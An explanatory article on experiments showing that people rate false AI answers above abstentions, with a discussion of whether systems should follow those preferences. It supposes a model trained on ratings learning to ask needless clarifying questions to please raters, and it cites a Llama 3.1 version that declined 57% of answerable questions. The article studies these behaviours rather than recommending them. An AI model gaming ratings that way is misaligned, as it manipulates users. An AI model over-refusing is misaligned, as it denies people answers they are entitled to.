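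People rated correct answers about 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than false ones, so ratings contain some information about truth. But they also rated false answers 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than abstentions. A developer could use ratings to choose between two answers, and use an answer key or the eventual outcome to decide whether the model should have answered at all.

Clarifying questions raised satisfaction in Zheng and colleagues' experiment even though most of the answers that followed were faulty. A model trained on such ratings could learn to ask questions because they make people feel understood, even when it doesn't need the information.

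### Should systems follow users' preferences?

There is a reasonable case for giving people the answers they prefer. Nahar and colleagues' participants weren't wholly fooled by the false answers, and a doubtful answer can be a useful starting point for someone who intends to check it. Abstaining also has drawbacks. In one test that the researchers cite, a version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest false statements when it answered but declined 57% of the questions that had an answer. Customers who get no answer from a careful system may switch to one that guesses. A wrong answer also does little harm on some questions, such as whether brown sugar is healthier than white.

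Asked about AI systems in general, participants agreed strongly that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average of 4.12 out of 5. They were evenly split on whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03), but when they rated individual replies, they clearly preferred getting an answer. To follow their preferences, a designer would therefore have to choose between what participants want in the moment and what they endorse on reflection.

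It would also serve some users badly. Nahar and colleagues measured each person's need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. People who scored high on it rated the system that never declined 0.41 points above the others, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. A system that adapted to this group's ratings would give more guesses to people who are worse at recognising when a guess is wrong.

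The case against guessing is stronger when a mistake is expensive or hard to notice, especially as occasional abstentions barely changed people's overall opinion of the system. For trivial questions, a hedged best guess is probably better. In both cases, a system can do much more to accommodate people's preferences than the experiment allowed. Instead of "I'm unable to answer that question," the shop's system could write that the standard delivery fee is refundable, that the terms don't mention express delivery, and that a colleague is checking. But if it has to do this for one in five customers, a good explanation may no longer help much, and the shop would do better to add the missing rule to its terms.
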